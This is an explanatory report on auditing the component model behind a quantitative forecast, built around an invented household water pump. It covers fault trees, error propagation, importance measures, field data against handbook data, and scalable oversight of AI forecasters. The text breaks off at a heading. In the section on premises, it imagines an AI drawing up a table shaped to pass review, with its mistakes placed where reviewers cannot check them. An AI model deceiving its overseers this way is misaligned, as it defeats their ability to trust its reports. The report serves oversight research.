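# Auditing the Component Model Behind a Quantitative Prediction

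## What it means to audit the model behind a number

A component audit is a way to check a prediction before anyone can compare it with the outcome. The reviewer examines what went into the prediction: how often each part fails, how hard people will use the product, which physical process wears it out, and how the forecaster combined these inputs. The practice comes from reliability engineering and risk analysis. It has also become a concern of AI oversight, because AI systems now make predictions that their users cannot quickly test.

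This report uses one invented example throughout. A manufacturer is about to launch a household water pump and asks an AI system what share of the pumps will still work after 10 years. The answer is 55%, with a short table of yearly failure rates below it: 0.02 for the seal, 0.01 for the bearing and 0.03 for the control board, all at 1,000 hours of use a year. The pump stops when any one of the three fails, so the rates add up to 0.06 a year. If that total holds steady for 10 years, about 55% of the pumps will still be running.

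The table and the adding-up together form a *component model*, which consists of a list of parts, an estimate for each part and a rule that combines the estimates into a predicted total. Each number in the table is a *component estimate*. The figure of 1,000 hours is both a component estimate and a *usage assumption*, which is an assumption about how, how often and where people use the product. The adding-up is the *combination rule*.

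### Three kinds of component model

Engineers often draw the model as a fault tree, a diagram that uses AND and OR to show which combinations of part failures cause a system to fail. For example, a stairwell goes dark if the bulb burns out OR the power fails, and the power fails only if the mains AND the backup battery are both down. The pump's fault tree is just three failures joined by a single OR.

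A Fermi estimate approximates an unfamiliar quantity by multiplying more familiar ones. For example, to estimate how many household pumps a town will replace next year, suppose the town has 50,000 households, one in ten has a pump, and 6% of pumps fail in a year. The estimate is then 300 pumps.

Other models describe a physical mechanism. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (2007) covers a common industrial case. Manufacturers cannot run a part for a decade before selling it, so they run it at a higher temperature, voltage or rate of use than a customer would, then use a physically reasonable statistical model to extrapolate to its life under normal conditions. They might, for example, keep a pump seal in very hot water for some weeks, then use a formula that relates heat to the ageing of rubber to estimate the seal's lifetime at household temperatures.

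One model's inputs can come from another model. The seal's 0.02 might come from such a hot-water test, and the 1,000 hours from a Fermi estimate (about two and three-quarter hours a day, every day of the year). A reviewer who reads only the table can't see where its numbers come from. Engineers have a standard for this problem, IEEE 1413, which was revised this June (IEEE, 2026). Under it, a reliability prediction for electronic hardware should come with enough information on its inputs, assumptions, data sources, methods and uncertainties for a user to weigh the risk of relying on it. CALCE's *Publication of IEEE Std 1413-2026*, from an engineering centre at the University of Maryland, explains that predictions differ so much in rigour and data quality that users may be unable to compare two of them for the same piece of hardware. The standard prescribes no method of prediction, and the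 reviewer still has to check whether the documented information is true. The AI's table for the pump would not meet even the documentation standard, since it doesn't show where 0.02 came from.

### Why the reviewer cannot wait for the outcome

The direct way to test the 55% figure is to sell the pumps and count how many still work after ten years. But the manufacturer has to set the warranty and choose a seal supplier before the first sale, so the result would come too late to inform those decisions.

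Past predictions of this length provide little guidance. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked at the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because they were often too vague to score. Research has not filled the gap since. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says this is because scientists do not want to wait fifty years for a result, nor gamblers for a payoff.

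All this applied to human forecasts too, but AI makes it more pressing for two reasons. First, the AI's prediction may be better than the reviewer's own. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and has extrapolated since then, a method it concedes grows less reliable with time. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, emphasizes this weakness. But on September 5 an AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a live tournament, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence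 now beats some of the best human forecasters*. None of these results concerns ten-year questions about pumps, but they are enough to undermine the old check, in which an expert makes a private estimate and distrusts any answer far from it. If the expert would have guessed 70%, the gap between that guess and the AI's answer could be the expert's mistake.

The second reason is training. A developer improves an AI forecaster by rewarding good answers, which requires a way to judge them during training. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses events that have already resolved: the model sees only information from before a chosen date, makes a prediction, and is rewarded according to what happened afterwards. That works where outcomes exist. A developer could train on pumps that went on sale in 2016, but a new control board has no history from that year. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* addresses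 the worry that a model that aims only for quickly verifiable success may do poor work on distant questions. It proposes having the model predict its own next prediction, using that next prediction as an intermediate reward, and using the real outcome at the last step. With yearly steps, the pump forecast would earn its first reward after one year instead of ten. The intermediate rewards are only as good as the later predictions, and someone may still want grounds for trusting those.

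Researchers study such difficulties as problems of *scalable oversight*, the methods for supervising AI work that people could not judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to Amodei and colleagues, who asked in 2016 how to make limited human oversight sufficient for training, and to Bowman and colleagues, who in 2022 emphasized systems that may outperform their supervisors. Training on human judgement usually involves people rating a model's answers. Paul Christiano, who helped introduce this method, told reporters that it is "extremely difficult to scale" and will probably break down at some point (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*).

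A component audit of an AI's prediction belongs to the branch of this work that splits a hard evaluation into simpler problems which people can supervise, then recombines them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists two older proposals of this kind, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by the research organisation Ought, makes the clearest case for judging how a result was produced instead of the result itself. It names multi-year forecasting among the tasks where outcome data are expensive or impossible to get. Its example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work, although nobody had flown one before, because it consisted of well-understood modules and its deployment followed a well-understood plan.

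The evidence that this carries over to AI is mixed. *Calibrating Conservatism* cites work in which feedback on each step of a mathematical solution worked better than feedback on the final answer alone. Mathematics is an easier case, because a reader can often tell whether a step is valid by looking at it, which nobody can do with a bearing's failure rate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls it unclear whether the main proposals work for loosely defined research tasks, and *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. Ought itself concedes that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on results replaced those with a designed structure.

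### Track record, consistency and plausibility

Three other checks are available on the day of the forecast, and each is easy to confuse with a component audit.

A reviewer can look at the forecaster's track record, which is evidence about the forecaster. It supports a particular number only so far as the new question resembles the old ones. An AI's good record on elections and share prices, for example, is little evidence about its forecasts on rubber seals. A track record can also fail to carry over in unexpected places. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions (if this happens, how likely is that?) than on plain ones. Astral Codex Ten also reports that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress year after year while doing well elsewhere.

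A reviewer can also test whether the forecasts are logically consistent. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked eight language models sets of related questions and measured how far the answers broke ten rules of probability. A forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite breaks one of these rules. An AI that gave the pump a 55% chance of lasting 10 years and a 60% chance of lasting 12 would break another, since every pump that lasts 12 years has lasted 10. Consistency can be scored at once, and among forecasters that beat random guessing, the more consistent ones were also more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9 for some rules and almost none for others.

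Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers until they agreed with one another. It became more consistent only on the rules it had optimised for, and its accuracy did not improve. This is roughly what one should expect, since a forecast of 55% survival and 45% failure is as consistent as one of 30% and 70%. Like an audit, a consistency check can catch a total that does not follow from the AI's stated chances that each part survives, but it cannot catch a stated seal rate of 0.02 where the truth is 0.05 if the AI computes correctly from that rate.

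Finally, the reviewer can read the explanation and judge whether it is convincing. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives an example. Alexander asked a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes the system gave 7% and described four requirements that must all be met: vaccines against more than 200 viruses, a tight development timeline, public willingness to use the products, and a way to measure the decline. The printed explanation reads well and hints at how the requirements combine, but it gives no probability for any of them. A reader can therefore agree with every line without knowing whether the probabilities multiply to 7%, 2% or 20%.

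Persuasiveness by itself is also a poor guide to accuracy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that debate, in which two AI instances argue before a judge, works only if true arguments are systematically more persuasive to that judge, which may not always be the case. Fluent prose can also easily hide the kinds of weaknesses current systems have. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company and thinks highly of its product, says the agents sometimes misapply probability and sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make. A component audit requires the reviewer to set the explanation aside and check each figure against outside evidence, such as warranty returns for the same seal.

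### The audit as an argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made a point about risk estimates that applies to any calculated prediction. An expert who calculates a probability has given the probability of the event *on condition that the argument behind it is sound*. Write X for the event and A for the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

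The calculation gives only P(X | A). In their example, a report gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion. If the chance of a flaw in the report is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the probability rises to just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. So small a doubt barely changes a moderate probability like the pump's 55%, but a larger one can. Suppose the manufacturer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the AI's model is unsound, and would expect only 30% of pumps to last in that case. The figure to plan with is then 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2, or 50%.

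The purpose of an audit is to find out how much of that doubt is deserved. Ord and colleagues split soundness into an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation. For a reviewer with a table of parts in hand, a finer division is more useful. The conclusion that the predicted total is right rests on six premises:

1. The component estimates are right for the actual conditions of use.
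2. No important component is missing.
3. The model has the dependence between components right.
4. The combination rule is right.
5. The reviewer can judge components reliably.
6. The model shown is the source of the number, and its author did not shape it to mislead.

"Right" here means close enough for the decision, which is also how Ord and colleagues use "adequate". A warranty can still work if the true figure is 52%, but probably not if it is 35%.

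Each premise could fail for the pump. The seal's failure rate may be accurate for clean water in a laboratory but far too low for a house with a sandy well. The table omits the motor winding. A leaking seal may drip onto the control board and make it fail too, but the model treats the two failures as unrelated. Adding up constant rates is only valid if a bearing in its ninth year is no more likely to fail than a new one.

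A reviewer may also be unable to tell whether the model is right. In a one-year test of 100 seals, one would expect two failures at a rate of 0.02 and four at a rate of 0.04, so a result of three fits both about equally well. A long model can become what researchers call an obfuscated argument, in which each step looks likely to be right and nobody can locate the flaw. The title of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) refers to this danger. The AI may also have reached 55% some other way, perhaps from the average life of similar appliances, and then drawn up the table to match. Ought raises a milder version of this worry about MuZero, a game-playing AI with a part called the "dynamics network". The name suggests that this part models how the game unfolds, but training fitted all the parts jointly to earn reward, so it need not do so.

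The sixth premise matters because the reviewer can only judge whether the estimates, the list, the dependence and the rule are right. If all four are right, then 55% is right, wherever the AI got it. But the reviewer's judgement could be wrong, and the last two premises are needed to justify relying on it. Honest mistakes can fall anywhere in the table, including places where the reviewer is competent to find them, whereas a table shaped to pass review will have its mistakes where the reviewer lacks that competence.

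Premises 2 to 4 concern composition, and they can be false even when every component estimate is correct. A *composition error* is a missing part, a wrong dependence or a wrong combination rule, none of which lies in any single component estimate. A reviewer who checks the pump's table and confirms 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03 against good data has tested only the first premise. Ord and colleagues give the example of a Mars spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because Lockheed Martin's control software used imperial units and the NASA software that received its output was written for metric ones. Someone who inspected either program alone could have found no error in its arithmetic. Oversight methods that use human verdicts on subtasks to judge the main task can fail in the same way, because every verdict can be correct even if the subtasks together don't amount to the main task.

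## How component estimates combine into a total

A reviewer can repeat the short calculation behind the pump's 55% by hand. This shows whether the AI's arithmetic is correct and how far a mistake in any one line of the table would move the answer, which the reviewer needs to know before deciding how closely to check that line.

### From the top event to a probability

A fault tree begins with the failure that the analyst wants to explain, called the *top event*. For the pump, this is "the pump stops within ten years". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) advises working down from the top event in small steps. The analyst writes down its immediate causes, then the immediate causes of each of those, and stops at failures that need no further breakdown. These are the *basic events*, which the pump's tree reaches in one step.

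Gates connect the levels. The event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it happens, and the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. Vesely and colleagues describe the events below an OR gate as more specific versions of the event above. For example, a pump that stops because of its seal is one kind of stopped pump. The events below an AND gate are causes that produce the event above only in combination. A reviewer can use this distinction to check a tree. If something below an OR gate could not cause the failure without a further fault, the analyst has probably left out an AND gate. In the stairwell example, putting "the mains is down" directly below the OR would be a mistake, because the backup battery would keep the lights on.

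When the parts fail independently of one another, the probabilities follow from two formulas:

AND: P = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula uses survival probabilities because the event above the gate is avoided only if every part survives. *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers, gives a small example. Three parts with failure probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 sit below an AND gate, so the chance that all three fail is 0.012. An OR gate combines that result with a fourth part, whose failure probability is 0.1, and the top event has a probability of 0.1108. Nearly all of the risk comes from the fourth part, although two of the others are much less reliable.

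The pump's table gives yearly rates, which the reviewer needs to convert into probabilities. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives the standard formula. If a part fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it fails within a time t is 1 − e^(−λt). A constant rate means that failures are random, with none caused by early defects or wear. Over ten years, the chance of failure is 18.1% for the seal, 9.5% for the bearing and 25.9% for the control board. The chance that all three survive is 0.819 × 0.905 × 0.741, or 0.549.

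The AI got the same answer by adding the rates, which works because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

e^(−0.02t) · e^(−0.01t) · e^(−0.03t) = e^(−0.06t)

The probability that a pump survives ten years is e^(−0.6), or 55%. The mean life of a part or system with a constant failure rate is one divided by the rate, so the average pump lasts 1/0.06 = 16.7 years. Half the pumps will have stopped by about 11.6 years, but a minority that last much longer raise the average. Only the rates can be added. The parts' three ten-year failure probabilities sum to 54%, above the pump's correct failure probability of 45%, because the sum counts a pump twice if two of its parts fail.

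### Redundant parts and minimal cut sets

Suppose the manufacturer adds a second control board that runs alongside the first, and either board can drive the pump alone. The pump now loses control only if both boards fail. If the boards fail independently, the probability of this is 0.259 × 0.259, or 6.7%, and ten-year survival rises from 55% to 69%. A power surge that destroys both boards would break the independence assumption. The reviewer can no longer calculate survival by adding failure rates, because a pair of boards has no constant rate. The pair hardly ever fails in the first year and becomes more likely to fail later, when one board may already have failed.

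A *cut set* is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is *minimal* if removing any one event leaves a set that no longer causes the top event. The pump with two boards has three minimal cut sets: failure of the seal, failure of the bearing, and failure of both boards. Failure of both the seal and the bearing is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal because either failure alone would stop the pump.

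The list of minimal cut sets is useful even without probabilities. A reviewer can show each entry to an engineer and ask whether that combination would stop the pump. An entry with a single event identifies a part that has no backup. NASA adds that an entry of identical parts, such as the two boards, should make the analyst suspect a shared cause.

Cut sets also prevent a common mistake in arithmetic. Suppose both boards draw power from one supply, which has a 10% chance of failing within ten years. The pump loses control if board 1 or its supply fails, and board 2 or its supply fails. Write B₁ and B₂ for the boards, S for the supply, + for OR and · for AND:

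(B₁ + S) · (B₂ + S) = B₁·B₂ + B₁·S + S·B₂ + S·S = S + B₁·B₂

*An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, by Andrews and Lunt, sets out the rules behind the last step. S·S reduces to S, because requiring the same event twice is the same as requiring it once. B₁·S and S·B₂ drop out because S alone is enough to cause a loss of control. The minimal cut sets are therefore the supply alone and the two boards together, and the chance of losing control is 1 − 0.9 × 0.933, or 16%. Working up the tree gate by gate would give a 33% chance of failure on each side, and multiplying the two would give 11%. The numbers going into that calculation are correct, but it treats the one power supply as two independent supplies.

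### How far a tolerance carries

Evidence can at most show that the seal's rate is within some tolerance of 0.02, and the combination rule determines how that tolerance affects the total.

If each true rate lies within 20% of its estimate, the true total also lies within 20% of 0.06, because the highest possible total is 1.2 × 0.02 + 1.2 × 0.01 + 1.2 × 0.03, which equals 1.2 × 0.06. The same holds for any number of parts. The 20% applies to the failure rate, though, and its effect on survival depends on the length of the prediction. With a total rate between 0.048 and 0.072, between 49% and 62% of pumps last ten years, and between 24% and 38% last twenty. If the errors in the three rates are also independent, some will tend to offset others, so a typical error of 20% in each rate produces a typical error of only about 12% in the total.

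Errors can grow much more when component estimates are multiplied than when they are added. The Fermi estimate of 300 pumps for a town was a product of three factors. Estimating how much households spend on new pumps takes two more: 80% of owners replace a failed pump instead of repairing it, and a new one costs $250. The product of all five is $60,000. If each factor is 20% too high, the product is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times the true value, which is about $24,000. A reviewer checking each factor separately might have accepted all five as roughly right.

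The yearly failure rates in the pump's table assume 1,000 hours of use a year. If wear is proportional to running time, each rate is implicitly a product of this kind, an hourly failure rate multiplied by 1,000. Suppose the true hourly rates and hours of use are each within 20% of their estimates. The true yearly total can then be up to 44% above the estimate (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44) or up to 36% below it (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), so ten-year survival could be anywhere from 42% to 68%. A reviewer who checked the three rates to within 20% but assumed the hours were correct would have reported 49% to 62%.

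All five factors in a product will rarely be wrong in the same direction by the same amount. If their errors are independent, the typical error in the product follows a square-root rule. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and for independent errors in a sum the variances add. Suppose factor i is typically wrong by a multiple fᵢ, meaning that one standard deviation on the log scale is ln fᵢ. The product is then typically wrong by

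f = exp √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + … + (ln fₙ)²]

With n equally uncertain factors, this reduces to f₁ raised to the power √n. Five factors that are each typically wrong by a factor of 2 give a combined error factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7, which is well below the worst case of 2⁵ = 32 but more than twice the error of any single factor. If the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, the product will be within a factor of 4.7 of the truth about two-thirds of the time.

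Because the rule adds squares, the worst factor dominates the total error. If one factor is typically off by 10× and four others by 1.5× each, their product is typically off by 11.5×. Eliminating the error in the four better factors would reduce that only to 10×, whereas reducing the worst factor's error from 10× to 3× would reduce it to 3.9×. A reviewer who divides time evenly among the five factors therefore spends most of it on the four that barely affect the total error.

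Failure rates estimated from real data are often uncertain by more than a factor of 2. NASA describes this uncertainty with an "error factor". Dividing the median rate by the error factor gives the 5th percentile, and multiplying gives the 95th. In a sample of Space Shuttle data, NASA lists a burst disk, a part that breaks to relieve pressure, with a median leakage rate of about 6.6 per million hours and an error factor of 15. Its 90% range therefore runs from about 0.4 to 99 per million hours.

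Most fault trees mix the two forms, since an AND gate multiplies probabilities and an OR gate roughly adds them when they are small. In Ruijters and Stoelinga's example, doubling all three probabilities below the AND gate raises their joint probability eightfold, from 0.012 to 0.096. No simple formula covers such mixtures, so most software uses Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for each component from its range of uncertainty, calculates the total, and repeats this 10,000 times or more to show how widely the totals vary.

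### When checked ranges guarantee the total

Typical errors depend on assumptions about how the errors behave. There is also a stronger result that needs none. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the true values of the components and f the combination rule. Suppose that:

- the list of parts, the dependence between them and the rule are right, so that the true total is f(x₁, …, xₙ);
- the total never falls when one component rises and the others stay the same;
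- each true value xᵢ lies between a low value lᵢ and a high value uᵢ that the reviewer has checked.

Then the true total lies between f(l₁, …, lₙ) and f(u₁, …, uₙ).

To prove these limits, we start with every component at its low value and raise the components one at a time to their true values. The total never falls, so the true total is at least f(l₁, …, lₙ). Raising them from their true values to their high values gives the upper limit.

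Suppose a reviewer concludes from warranty returns and test reports that the pump's seal has a failure rate between 0.015 and 0.03, its bearing between 0.008 and 0.015, and its board between 0.02 and 0.04. The total rate is then between 0.043 and 0.085, so between 43% and 65% of pumps will last ten years. If the manufacturer can afford the warranty when only 40% of pumps last that long, it can go ahead without a more precise estimate.

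This guarantee holds even if the estimates are all wrong in the same direction, because the limits allow for that, but allowing for it makes the range wider. If five estimates are each certain to be within a factor of 2 of the true value, their product is certain only to be within a factor of 32. The guarantee also requires every component range to contain the true value. If each of the pump's three ranges independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all three do is only 73%. With 20 such ranges, it is 12%. If a component range is wrong, the total may still fall within its limits, but this is no longer guaranteed.

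Ordinary fault trees meet the condition that the total rises with every component. Ruijters and Stoelinga call such trees *coherent*, meaning that if a set of failures makes the system fail, adding more failures never makes it work again. So if the parts are independent, making any part more likely to fail never makes the system less likely to fail.

Using the high value for every component does not always give the upper limit for the total. In an example from Andrews and Lunt, gas reaches a flame and causes a fire if a closed valve fails open, unless the pipe is blocked. A higher chance of blockage lowers the chance of fire, so the upper limit requires the low value for blockage. Andrews and Lunt advise assuming "no miracles", meaning that if the normal working of a part lets the fault spread, the analyst should assume that the part works normally. Leaving out the blockage makes the fault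 tree coherent again but somewhat overstates the risk.

Sometimes a reviewer cannot tell whether raising a component's value raises or lowers the total. Borgonovo and Smith (2011), in *A Study of Interactions in the Risk Assessment of Complex Engineering Systems*, explain that a system's reliability is a *multilinear* function of its component probabilities, which means that its graph is a straight line when one probability varies and the others stay fixed. A straight line reaches its highest and lowest points at its ends. The total therefore reaches its extremes when every component is at one end of its range or the other, and the reviewer can find them by trying every combination of ends. This takes eight calculations for three components and more than a million for 20, compared with only two when the directions are known.

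### Which components deserve the time

Reviewers seldom have time to check every line equally well. Reliability engineers rank components with *importance measures*, which Lambert (1975), in *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis*, describes as a way to find a system's weaknesses, much like a sensitivity analysis. NASA defines four:

- Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the top event's probability that comes from minimal cut sets containing the part.
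- Risk reduction worth is how much the top event's probability would fall if the part could not fail.
- Risk achievement worth is how much it would rise if the part were certain to fail.
- Birnbaum importance is the difference between the top event's probability with the part certain to fail and with the part unable to fail.

For the original pump with one board, where the top event has a probability of 0.451, the values are as follows.

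| Part | Chance of failing in 10 years | Fussell-Vesely | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Bearing | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Control board | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

The board ranks highest. A board that never failed would raise ten-year survival from 55% to 74%. Risk achievement worth is the same for all three parts because any one failure stops the pump. The Fussell-Vesely values add up to more than 1 because some pumps would have two failed parts.

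In larger systems the differences are often much greater. Andrews and Lunt analyse a control system meant to keep a tank from overfilling. One of its seven components, a relay, has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.78 because the tank overfills whenever the relay sticks, while five of the others score below 0.1. NASA reports that in many past analyses fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the top event's probability. The gaps between groups of events were often so large that the ranking hardly depended on precise data. An auditor may therefore be able to settle most of a long table by checking a few lines.

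A designer can use these rankings directly to decide what to improve, but an auditor also has to consider how wrong each estimate might be. Adding 0.01 to the pump's total yearly rate lowers ten-year survival from 55% to 50%, whichever part it comes from. Suppose thousands of warranty returns establish the board's rate to within 10%, or 0.003, while the bearing's rate of 0.01 comes from a supplier's brochure and the true rate could be three times as high. The bearing's rate could then be off by 0.02, nearly seven times the possible error in the board's rate, so the auditor should check the bearing first even though it ranks last in almost every column of the table.

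An estimate that is far too low can also make a part seem less important than it is. If the AI had written 0.002 for the seal instead of 0.02, the seal's Fussell-Vesely importance would have dropped from 0.40 to 0.06, and a reviewer working down that ranking might never have reached it. Its Birnbaum importance would still be 0.67 because, as Andrews and Lunt note, that measure does not depend on the part's own probability of failure. It therefore makes sense for an audit to multiply each part's Birnbaum importance by the largest plausible error in its failure probability, and to check the parts with the largest results first.

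Borgonovo and Smith identify a different problem with the usual measures, which change one component at a time. In the pump with two boards, making either board certain to fail raises the top event's probability by 0.14, so adding the two separate effects gives 0.28. Making both certain to fail at once raises it by 0.69. This matters to an auditor because the same estimate, 0.03 a year, is used for both boards, so a mistake in it affects them together. The interaction is negligible for small changes, but when Borgonovo and Smith applied their method to a NASA model of a lunar mission, they found that ignoring interactions could lead managers to concentrate on the wrong components.

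All these measures take the model as given, so they rank the parts it lists but cannot identify a missing one. NASA warns that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst judged realistic, and Andrews and Lunt say that no set of rules can guarantee a correct tree. If the motor winding, which the pump's table omits, fails at a rate of 0.04 a year, it is the pump's least reliable part, even though the importance table would still rank the control board first, and only 37% of pumps will last ten years.

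## Whether the component figures fit the actual conditions of use

Suppose careful tests produced every rate in the pump's table, but buyers run their pumps for 2,000 hours a year instead of 1,000. If all wear is proportional to running time, each yearly rate doubles. The total rises from 0.06 to 0.12, and the share of pumps that survive ten years falls from 55% to e^(−1.2), or 30%. The parts still fail as often per hour as they did in the tests, but they run for twice as many hours.

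An auditor can run this calculation in reverse to find how much use would change the conclusion. In the earlier example, the manufacturer could afford the warranty if at least 40% of pumps lasted ten years. That requires a total failure rate of no more than 0.092 a year, which the pump reaches at about 1,530 hours of use a year, or 4.2 hours a day. The auditor only needs to know whether the average household is likely to run its pump for more than that, not the exact figure. Differences between households matter much less here than the average. If half of them run the pump for 500 hours a year and half for 1,500, 57% of pumps last ten years, which is close to the original 55%.

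How fast parts age depends on more than running time. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of how the US military develops reliable equipment, gives the example of a home computer. The same parts will age at different speeds depending on whether the owner shuts the computer down after every session and whether it sits by a sunny window or near an air conditioner. The council lists three ways to estimate such loads: records from similar products, field trials and service records, and sensors in products in use. It considers sensors the most accurate. Records from similar products can mislead, since a washing machine in a commercial laundry runs more often than one at home and under more varied loads. Likewise, records from an older pump sold mostly to farms would be a poor guide to household use.

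Failure rates usually come from a published handbook, records of products in service, accelerated tests, or a model of the physical process that makes the part fail.

### Handbook rates against field data

The best-known handbook is MIL-HDBK-217, which the US military used from the 1960s and last revised in 1995. An engineer looks up a base failure rate for a type of electronic part, which the compilers obtained by fitting a curve to past failures, and multiplies it by several adjustment factors. For one common kind of transistor the formula is

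λ = λ_b · π_T · π_R · π_S · π_Q · π_E

where λ_b is the base rate and the other terms are factors for temperature, power rating, voltage stress, quality and environment. Peter, Das and Pecht (2015), in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, an appendix to the council's report, object that the environment factor represents a broad category such as "ground mobile" and not a particular amount of vibration or humidity. The multiplication is a further problem. If each of the six numbers is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, the square-root rule gives a typical error of 1.5^√6, or about 2.7, in the result.

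An auditor who finds a handbook rate in a table can check which parts it came from and how old the data are. Peter and colleagues describe engineers who applied the handbook's formula for 4K memory chips to 64K chips and got a predicted mean time between failures of 13 seconds. That number is obviously wrong, but an extrapolation that was off by a factor of five would look normal. The handbook also covers only electronics, so it could supply a rate for the pump's control board but not for its seal or bearing. Quanterion's *Making Sense Out of the Reliability Prediction Business* describes two similar collections for mechanical parts, and warns that mechanical systems often wear out, which makes a constant rate doubtful.

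Peter and colleagues also compare predictions by this method and its close relatives with experience. Of 14 products, mostly computer and aircraft equipment, 12 ran for at least twice the predicted time between failures, including one that ran for 12.2 times the prediction. The other two achieved only 0.54 and 0.64 of the predicted time. Peter and colleagues also write that office computers beat their predictions by three orders of magnitude, but the ratios in their own table are 7.5 and 11.8. In an army survey of defence systems, the predicted time exceeded the demonstrated time for every system, by factors from 1.2 to 218. Since the method errs in both directions, no single factor can correct it.

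A handbook could still be useful for choosing between designs if it ranked them correctly. In 1987, candidate military radios from nine vendors went through a test with these results:

| Vendor | Predicted hours between failures | Observed hours between failures |
|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 |
| D | 2,000 | 624 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 |
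| H | 2,840 | 1,160 |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 |

Radios D and E had the same prediction, but D ran twelve times as long. The two lowest predictions belonged to poor radios, and the rank correlation between the columns is about 0.54, but nine radios are too few to distinguish that from chance. The army survey also found that the predictions could not be used to compare systems.

All these comparisons concern whole systems, so they do not test the part rates in isolation. In two surveys that Peter and colleagues cite, parts accounted for only 22% and 16% of failures in electronic systems. Most of the other failures came from causes such as design and manufacturing, which a sum of part rates omits. These omitted causes could explain why the defence systems failed sooner than predicted, but not why the other products lasted longer, because an omitted cause can only add failures. The part rates for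 those longer-lasting products must have been too high by at least the ratio of measured to predicted times.

The National Research Council concluded that the handbook and its descendants have "grave deficiencies" and that military developers should stop using them.

### Disk drives and their data sheets

A manufacturer's data sheet is more specific than a general handbook because it describes one product, but its failure figures may still not come from observing that product in use. *Disk failures in the real world* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2007) compared data sheets for disk drives with replacement records covering about 100,000 disks at supercomputing centres and internet companies. The data sheets gave a mean time to failure of 1 million to 1.5 million hours. A million hours is 114 years, so nobody had observed a disk for that long. Manufacturers calculate the mean time to failure by estimating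 a yearly failure rate from accelerated tests or earlier products, then dividing the number of hours in a year by that rate.

The data sheets imply that between 0.58% and 0.88% of disks fail each year. Customers replaced 3.01% a year on average, and 13.5% in the worst group of disks still within their nominal five-year life. A company with 10,000 disks that relied on the highest data-sheet rate would have expected 88 replacements a year, but would have made about 300 at the average replacement rate.

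Part of the gap comes from the definition of failure. Customers replace a disk when it fails their own test, and one manufacturer reported finding no fault in 43% of returned disks. If only the other 57% had really failed, the average rate would still be 1.7%, about twice the highest data-sheet figure. The right definition depends on the decision. A pump manufacturer has to pay for handling a returned pump even if the pump works, so a laboratory rate that counts only broken seals would be too low for setting its warranty.

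Conditions of use probably explain some of the rest. Schroeder and Gibson point out that accelerated tests assume a certain temperature, workload and standard of handling, which real machine rooms may not provide. They also found that cheaper disks were replaced at about the same rate as those the industry considers most reliable. This may mean that operating conditions, which all the disks in a room share, matter more than the type of disk. This evidence is indirect because the study did not vary the conditions.

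In the records, disk replacement rates also rose year after year, with no steady period. In the fourth and fifth years of one large cluster, they were 7 to 10 times what the data sheets implied. Engineers often expect a "bathtub curve" instead, in which the failure rate is high at first because of manufacturing defects, then low and steady for some years, then high again as parts wear out.

An auditor who receives field records should therefore ask how old the products in them were. Suppose 2% of the pump's seals fail in their first year. If the failure rate stayed constant, 82% of seals would last ten years, but only 13% would if it grew in proportion to age. Even perfectly accurate warranty returns from the first year can't distinguish the two cases, so the auditor needs returns from older seals or knowledge of how seals wear.

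### Extrapolating from a hot test

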